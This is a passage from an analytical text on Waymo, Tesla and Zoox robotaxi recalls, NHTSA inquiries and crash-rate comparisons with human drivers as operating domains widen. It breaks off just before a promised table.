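Investigators spent months on each of the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. Most failures of robotaxis now in service are less serious. The best public record of them comes from NHTSA, which publishes manufacturers' recall reports and the reasons for its own inquiries. Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026.

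Waymo owns all its cars and can update recalled ones itself, without anyone taking them to a garage. It had sometimes finished the update before it filed the recall report. The reports give the share of recalled cars with the defect as 100% because the cars run the same software. A recall of 4,000 cars therefore mainly shows that Waymo's fleet is about that size, and gives little information about how often the fault occurs.

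NHTSA's inquiries have several stages. A preliminary evaluation looks at the scope and cause of a suspected defect, and an engineering analysis studies the defect in more depth. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall was adequate. NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo on November 6, 2026.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026).

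Waymo submitted its recall report on May 6. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. It describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a potentially impassable lane. The car in San Antonio had detected the hazard, so better detection alone might not have saved it. The software also needed a rule to stop for possible deep water.

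The report's field for the cause is blank. The report also omits the depth of the water, the car's speed, and the reason the fault was limited to faster roads. A car that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind, so the software may have required stronger evidence before stopping there. But this is a guess, and outsiders can't judge whether a proposed repair would address the cause unless the cause is stated.

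On the day of the accident, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed the cars' maps to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. These changes narrowed what the report calls the "approved scope of operation". In effect, Waymo reduced the operating domain because the car could not handle everything in it. All the affected cars had the new limits by the end of that day, four days before Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.

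This was an interim remedy, and Waymo said it was still developing the final one. On May 11, NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has done so.

The new limits that keep cars away from likely floods do not repair the software, and a Waymo stopped in deep water in Atlanta a month after they took effect.

### Chains and gates

Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. In some cases the problem was how the software detected the barrier, and in others how it responded.

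NHTSA had opened an inquiry in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven of these collisions. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. At least one of the nine had happened before the inquiry began, so NHTSA's initial list was evidently incomplete.

Waymo said that it had already identified the problem and was working on it when the inquiry began. Its software release of November 7, 2024, reached the whole fleet by December 26 and, according to the company, made such collisions much less likely. Waymo decided on a recall in May 2025, more than four months after the last car received the update.

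During the inquiry, Waymo and NHTSA also discussed how to evaluate "comparative risk", which presumably means the risk compared with human drivers. That comparison is more useful for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road at all than for deciding whether to fix a specific fault, such as driving into chains.

### Stopped school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV showed a Waymo driving around a bus stopped this way. NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17, and its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the reason.

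NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on December 10, traces the failure to a software release of August 20, 2025. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and before the release this feature had caused no known trouble with stopped school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. Afterward, a Waymo stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

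The car had detected the bus and had stopped, or begun to stop, as the law requires. The failure came from a conflict between two reasonable rules, which an update to a third part of the software exposed. Testing the courtesy feature before August would not have revealed the problem. Improving one part of the software can change how the whole fleet behaves in other situations, a disadvantage that a ride's guide rail does not have.

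Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. The company's own monitoring found the case. On October 30, Waymo decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by November 17. The report mentions 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had a longer list, with 19 cases since the school year began. In one, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because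 it considered its software fixes sufficient.

The district's request would have narrowed the operating domain by time of day, much as Waymo had narrowed it by weather after the flood. But Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day, including commuting hours. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* reports that Waymo received a 20th citation in Austin after saying it had solved the problem. Schools in Atlanta had counted six cases.

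### A wrong answer from remote assistance

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the fix, an empty Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

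The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its operations centre a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

This failure differed from the one Waymo had repaired. The car sent a question to a human assistant, as it was designed to do when uncertain, and the assistant gave the wrong answer. Better recognition of school buses might have made the question unnecessary, but the same mistake could happen again if the car still relied on the assistant whenever it was uncertain. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause.

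Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, four before the Waymo moved off and one after it. Waymo therefore has some reason to compare its cars with human drivers, who break this law too. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had made the cars better than people at stopping for school buses.

Even if that is true, a parent in Austin might reasonably expect more of Waymo than of a human driver, because a fault in shared software, unlike one driver's mistake, can repeat wherever a Waymo meets a school bus.

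### Whether the school-bus fix worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened its recall query. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. It wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later cases. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that 2,895 cars are under examination.

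Most of the cases came after the fix partly because that period has been much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the remedy was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. Suppose the cars illegally passed ten buses in those two months, and the fix then cut the rate by two-thirds. They would pass another 15 over nine further months of school. Three-fifths of the cases would then fall after the fix, even though it had removed most of the problem. A growing fleet would push that share higher.

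NHTSA's summary shows that the problem continued after the fix, but it gives no monthly counts, so it can't be used to measure how much the fix helped. The January case suggests that the problem had more than one cause.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but part of the period was the school summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. A count of every encounter with a school bus would be stronger evidence, and Waymo could presumably produce one from its own data.

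### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls show several fixes failing in a row. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the roadworks were planned and the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures.

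On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo again restricted freeway driving. It said the cars either did not recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were passengers in a Waymo that entered a construction zone that month. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade describes traffic merging as lanes disappeared, and says that the car sped up, police chased it, and he thought they were going to die. Merging traffic could be one of the hazards the software was trying to avoid, but the recall report does not name those hazards.

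The June recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and had updated all of its driverless cars by June 29. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow a car that might already be inside one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistants could do for a car that had entered a zone. The company began returning to freeways on June 25.

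The slowing rule is sensible because it does not depend on perfect recognition. Driving slowly can make a mistake less dangerous even when the car's software detects only that road workers may be nearby.

Even so, the cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. In *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese daily Tiền Phong reports eight cases between October 1 and November 6 in which the cars did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On November 6, Waymo narrowed the cars' scope of operation to make further cases less likely. Three days later, three more cars entered a coned-off work area.

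Waymo added restrictions on November 10 and 11, and California barred it from the state's freeways on November 11. The company then withdrew from freeways in the rest of the country. On November 19, it filed a recall of 4,488 cars and announced it the next day. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company is still working on a software remedy. Waymo says none of these 11 cases caused a collision or an injury.

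The earlier remedies relied on the company or the car recognising a closure. Banning freeway trips is cruder but more dependable, because it depends only on identifying which roads are freeways. It also withdraws a service that Waymo had offered in California for about a year.

It is hard to say how much the June software helped. There were 13 cases in April and May and 11 in the autumn, but Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove or how many construction zones they met in either period. If they met three times as many closures in the autumn, the failure rate fell substantially. Even then, cars entered closed lanes after Waymo had judged them ready to return, which matters more to road workers than the rate.

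### The officer behind the traffic

The other November recall covered the same 4,488 cars and concerned a collision on May 8, 2026. A police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the Waymo moved off without a signal from the officer and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

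The software recognised the officer's signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of view. Uber's car in Tempe had also failed to keep useful information. A requirement to obey police officers is therefore incomplete unless it covers what the car should do when it can no longer see them.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash. It finished on November 6 and filed the recall 13 days later, partly because it had been discussing with NHTSA how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control. Waymo identified only one collision connected with the fault, so it is hard to tell from crash reports whether the correction works. A fleet could go a long time without another such collision even if nothing had improved.

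### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla has had problems similar to Waymo's. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. The agency knew of four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. A central question was whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor for it to work properly and respond appropriately.

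This resembles the older Autopilot crashes in Florida, but a remedy would be harder. A map can show that a highway has side roads but not that low sun is blinding a camera, so the system has to detect that its own view is poor.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after an empty one collided with a car in Las Vegas. The robotaxi's software had wrongly predicted the other car's movement, and Zoox corrected this with an update. Cars routinely pull out and stop on city streets, so no practical operating domain could exclude these movements.

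### How the failures relate to the operating domain

The table groups the cases by whether a car failed to recognise a condition outside its domain, mishandled an ordinary event inside it, or met something that the written domain did not clearly include or exclude.

| Case | Cars | What went wrong | Relation to the domain | Remedy or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, poor visibility, inquiry opened October 2024 | About 2.4 million | Crashes in glare, fog or dust | Possibly outside and not recognised | Subject of a federal inquiry |
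| Waymo, chains and gates, May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit barriers | Ordinary event inside, mishandled | Software, installed before the recall |
| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | Wrong prediction of another car's movement | Ordinary event inside, mishandled | Software |
| Waymo, school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars moved off while the stop arm was out | Ordinary event inside, mishandled | Software; NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
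| Waymo, flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Car slowed for water but did not stop | Left undecided | Weather limits and map changes; final remedy unclear |
| Waymo, freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered construction zones | Outside; often not recognised | Software; more cases from October |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes | Outside; often not recognised | No freeway trips; software in development |
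| Waymo, police signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Car moved off after losing sight of an officer | Ordinary event inside, mishandled | Software, completed November 6 |

Some of these labels are debatable. The car in San Antonio detected the water, so the flood does not belong with the conditions that a car failed to recognise. Waymo's approved domain in California sets no limit on water depth, and the remedy after San Antonio excluded "additional operating conditions", which suggests that Waymo had not excluded them before. The car made a bad decision about a condition that its domain did not exclude.

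A closed lane is outside the domain in a simpler sense, since ordinary drivers may not use it either. Some of the freeway cases could still count as mishandled events, because the software prioritized another hazard over the construction zone. The recall report does not list how many cars made each mistake.

In four of the six Waymo recalls, the cars had detected the hazard or signal in at least some of the incidents. They had detected the flood, the school buses and the officer, and in some of the collisions with barriers the car responded wrongly. A monitor that only checks whether conditions match the written domain would have helped little with the buses or the officer, because the cars were supposed to handle both.

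### How failures come to light

NHTSA learns about collisions more reliably than about dangerous manoeuvres that don't cause one. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and five days later submitted the formal crash report required by a standing federal order. NHTSA and the NTSB have both opened inquiries into the crash.

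The school-bus inquiry, in contrast, started with a television report. Austin's cases are unusually well documented, partly because the bus in the January case carried cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. A city without such cameras could have the same problem and appear to have none. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered other, unreported cases highly likely, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

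A simple count of recalls is therefore a poor way to compare the safety of two fleets, because better reporting can make a company look worse. If Waymo's own monitoring finds a fault before anyone is hurt, the resulting recall adds to its total, while a company that never looks for faults has none to report.

### Waymo's defence and its limits

Waymo describes its recalls as voluntary. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls the November filings "standard steps" in improving the technology as it takes on more complex driving. The company also points out that a software recall doesn't mean taking its cars off the road.

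These recalls were "voluntary" in that NHTSA did not order them, but the word can mislead. Waymo wrote that it made the chains-and-gates recall to meet its reporting obligations. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), refers to a recall conducted "pursuant to Federal law". Several recalls also followed federal inquiries or public complaints.

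Waymo's stronger argument is that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and that it can correct the whole fleet at once. It finished installing the school-bus correction in all affected cars 18 days after deciding on it. No authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. Almost all the incidents in Waymo's recall reports also ended without an injury.

Critics can still object that some of the fixes have not held. NHTSA is asking whether the school-bus remedy was adequate. California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent danger to the public after the company's cars repeatedly entered work zones. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* notes that the current remedy, as with the floods, is to keep the cars away from the problem.

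The critics are right about the freeways. Waymo resumed freeway driving after a remedy, and the same kind of failure recurred within about three months. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still be unfit for one part of its operating domain, so a good overall crash record is not enough to justify keeping the cars on freeways. The reasonable response is to remove freeways from the domain until the company has better evidence, as California did.

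### Weather, roadworks and school buses

The comparison with an amusement park fails in one respect. A park's operator controls the cars' surroundings, but Waymo doesn't control the rain in San Antonio, the cones on a California freeway or where a school bus stops.

But these hazards differ in how much warning the company could get. The Phoenix roadworks were planned, so somebody knew about them before the first Waymo passed a closure sign. School buses follow timetables and routes that the district knows. If road authorities and schools shared this information reliably, Waymo could keep its cars away from some of these hazards even though it doesn't control them. A flash flood comes with much less warning, and an officer may step into an intersection with none.

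Sharing information would also create new duties for people who did not ask for robotaxis. Highway crews would have to report each change to a closure, and school districts would have to keep robotaxi companies informed about school buses. Autopia's operator can require such reports from its own staff, but a robotaxi company has to persuade other organisations to provide them. Its cars also still have to cope when the information is late or wrong.

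The dispute in Austin was partly about who could decide when the cars drove. The school district knew when children would be boarding buses and asked Waymo to keep its cars away at those times. Waymo kept driving, and its January 12 request to remote assistance came at 7:55 a.m., within the hours the district had asked it to avoid.

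## What fleet crash statistics show as domains widen

Outsiders need to know both the number of crashes and the miles driven to work out how often robotaxis hurt people, but federal rules require companies to report only the crashes. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most of what outsiders know about robotaxi crash rates concerns Waymo.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. The company compares their crashes with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

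| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals reflect only the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they understate the uncertainty. The first row has the widest interval because it is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

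The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93.

These figures come from Waymo itself. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journal papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, but they still depend on Waymo for the mileage and, mostly, for the description of each crash.

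### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, it raises the human injury rate to compensate. It then weights each part of the city by how much its own cars drive there, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

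Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles in them. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi company counts its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. Nationally, there were 3.3 of these per million miles in 2022, but only 1.9 crashes. Using the lower figure would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

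Raw crash counts have a similar problem, because companies report very minor contacts that a human driver would ignore. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger handled the reporting problem differently. They read the written accounts of 977 incidents involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. After excluding cases such as crashes on private property, they thought a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22%.

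After exclusions, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

The judgements were subjective, and companies had redacted parts of many accounts. Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases against the robotaxis, which makes the result more conservative. They don't work for Waymo, but they used its mileage figures, and two of them had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Their paper was still a preprint in July.

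The two sets of results differ most for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate there only 35% below that of human drivers, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The two comparisons use different outcomes, years and streets. The institute's benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo then drove mostly in San Francisco.

On that wider benchmark, human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 on Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the institute's figure only to about 1.9, so most of the gap presumably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the busiest streets. Waymo's present rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark, but would be about 64% lower than the institute's adjusted figure. Waymo's crash rate is well below the human rate in both comparisons, but the size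 of the difference depends heavily on which streets the benchmark covers.

### Insurance claims and fault

Crash counts include collisions that the robotaxi did nothing to cause. Liability claims measure fault more closely, because people make them against the party they hold responsible. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with those for human drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for the driverless cars.

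Swiss Re also compared Waymo with a tougher benchmark, people driving recent models with modern driver assistance. The reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars. However, Waymo employees co-wrote the study, and the claims data are harder for outsiders to check than federal crash reports.

A journalist's review, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, supports the same conclusion. It examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone ran into a Waymo from another direction. The review relies on Waymo's own accounts of the crashes.

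Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Many drivers do hit Waymos from behind, but there is no sign that this happens more often than it does to human drivers, as it might if the cars braked unexpectedly.

### Miles the cars did not drive

A robotaxi that parks during storms has no crashes in them, but people keep driving. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 8 in storms, and drive 5% of their miles in storms. Their average is 4.2 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that matches the human rate in ordinary weather and never drives in storms would appear about 5% safer than people, even though it is no safer in the weather they both drive in.

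That bias is too small to account for an 82% reduction. The larger problem is that the miles don't show how the car would drive in a storm or in snow, which is rare in the five areas Waymo reports on and so is missing from both sides of the comparison.

Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the official estimates of human mileage are annual averages. This may bias the comparison against its cars. Some 41% of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The cars may be worse at night, or robotaxis may do more of their driving then, when people also crash more often.

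Low speeds probably improve Waymo's crash statistics. Nearly half its crashes in that study were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for many of those. Empty cars also help, because nobody was inside the Waymo to be hurt in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injuries.

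The comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles got past safely before an SUV steered around the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain.

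That car had plainly left its operating domain, and stopping created the danger. Under Waymo's rules, the crash would not count against the company, because the Waymo was apparently untouched and because the crash happened on a freeway.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical test. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* found no federal crash reports connecting Waymos with freeway construction in Phoenix. Six of the company's cars had driven into a freeway construction zone there in April 2026, but they don't appear in the crash data because they hit nothing.

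### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is

e^(−*rn*)

The probability of no fatal crashes in *n* miles, at a rate of *r* per mile, falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If a fleet has no fatal crashes in *n* miles, its rate is therefore below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure for American roads as a whole, would take 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, popularized this estimate in 2016.

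Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026. EVwire reports that its cars drive 4 million miles a week, so they must have passed it soon afterwards. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

1. In San Francisco in January 2025, a collision involving at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo killed a person and a domestic animal.
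2. In Arizona in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off.
3. In Dallas in August 2026, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian.

Leaving these deaths out would make the comparison unfair, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless. Two deaths raise the distance needed from 275 million to about 580 million miles, and three raise it to about 710 million.

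The national death rate is also a poor match because it counts people killed on every kind of road. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. On surface streets in the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six would be expected in 271 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two by the end of June. A fleet with the human rate would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test fatal crashes separately.

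Simulation can fill some of the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions include only the crashes that human drivers have, so they could not have revealed a fault specific to robotaxis, such as when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman under it.

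### From Phoenix to eleven cities

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars covered just 74,000 driverless miles that year. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles, and warned that any comparison had to account for roads, traffic, weather and hours.

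Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the service was running in 11 American cities by July 2026. Waymo had also started driving on freeways in November 2025, but had since withdrawn its cars from them twice. It operated in cities where floods are common, with the results already described in San Antonio and Atlanta. Driving in snow will come later. The company's new robotaxi, the Ojai, is better equipped for snowy roads, but it is being introduced first in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, where snow is rare.

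Waymo's average has held up during this growth. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported an injury rate 85% below the human benchmark over the first 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives that reduction as 80%. The reduction was 82% at the end of 2025 and in both updates since.

Crash counts have risen as fleets have driven more. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and another 186 by early October 2026. It drove about 5 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2024 and about 62 million in the following 18 months. Reports per mile have fallen by at least half. Part of that drop is due to a change in reporting rules in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor contacts.

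An average for the whole fleet can hide a bad result in one place, so the cities need looking at separately.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
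| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

From Waymo's Phoenix record, one could have correctly predicted a reduction in injury crashes in each of the other cities, but not its size or the crash rate. If the Phoenix crash rate had carried over, Los Angeles would have had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, but the actual rate is about 50% higher. If the percentage reduction had carried over instead, San Francisco would have had about 1.9, nearly three times the actual rate.

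A long driving record helps predict safety in a new domain to the extent that the earlier miles included the new conditions. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles before one of its cars entered floodwater in San Antonio. Very few of those miles can have involved deep water on a fast road, and only those few were evidence of how its cars would handle it.

Insurers face this whenever they have to price a risk with little history. Their usual method, credibility weighting, combines the local crash rate with the rate from elsewhere:

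estimate = *Z* × local rate + (1 − *Z*) × rate elsewhere

The weight *Z* given to local experience starts near zero and approaches one as that experience builds up. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this weighting to robotaxis whose operating domain changes. The method is a sensible compromise between trusting the old record completely and ignoring it, but it works badly if the new place has a hazard that the old ones lacked.

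### Waymo's map and Tesla's general driver

Waymo enters a city by mapping it and testing with people at the wheel. It then runs cars without drivers in a limited area, which it gradually enlarges. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July 2026 that Waymo was testing in Philadelphia but not yet offering driverless rides. To decide when to expand, Waymo relies on its internal process for judging whether each version of its software is ready. It argues that the good results so far are a reason to trust that process in new areas, but does not claim that its crash record alone justifies entering a new city.

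Tesla starts instead with a system meant to drive on roads in general. Owners already use its Full Self-Driving in many kinds of places, though they are responsible for watching the road. If the system became good enough to drive unsupervised, Tesla would not have to expand its domain street by street. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors the robotaxi service would reach half the American population by the end of 2025.

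In June 2025, Tesla launched a small service in part of Austin, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The service had an ordinary operating domain, limited by area and hours. In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time there from 10 to 11 p.m. Musk said the cars could not run later because the company was still working on pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac".

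There is little data on these cars. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin by February 2026, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* cites an estimate that the cars drove 800,000 miles in that period, or one crash every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, the average American driver has a minor crash every 229,000 miles.

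The conclusion that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people is shaky, though, because the robotaxi figure includes contacts that people would never report. A comparison with Waymo is a little better. Dagens puts Waymo's rate at one reported crash per 98,000 miles, which makes Tesla's rate look about 1.7 times as high, but with only 14 Tesla crashes, even that difference could be due to chance. It does count against Tesla that its cars had these crashes with a monitor aboard who could intervene, and that the company redacts its descriptions of them, so outsiders can't repeat for Tesla the analysis that Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo.

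In July 2026, Tesla said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with no supervision and "zero notable incidents". *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports the claim without defining "notable". If it means no crash that would be reported to the police, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 8 such crashes per million miles, twice the human rate in the institute's study. Ordinary human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

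Tesla's fleet had grown to an estimated 1,000 cars by October, when NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that the cars sped in school zones. The agency had no crashes on file related to the petition. The following month, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, argued in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes were growing faster than miles driven.

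Tesla owners have covered an enormous distance with Full Self-Driving, but the crash rate over those miles reflects both the software and the drivers who correct it. The mix of roads also keeps changing. Motorhead notes that city streets rose from 36% to 42% of the miles within a year. City driving produces more crashes per mile, so that shift alone could raise the overall crash rate. Tesla's general design may let it enter new places faster than Waymo, but the company would still need to collect driverless miles there.

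### Evidence for a boundary that moves

Autopia's boundary is fixed, so its operator can learn from the same short track for decades. A robotaxi company has to start learning again whenever it adds a city, a class of road or a kind of weather. How long this takes depends on which type of harm the company wants to rule out. For each type, the table gives how far a fleet would have to drive without a crash of that kind to show, with 95% confidence, that it was better than human drivers.

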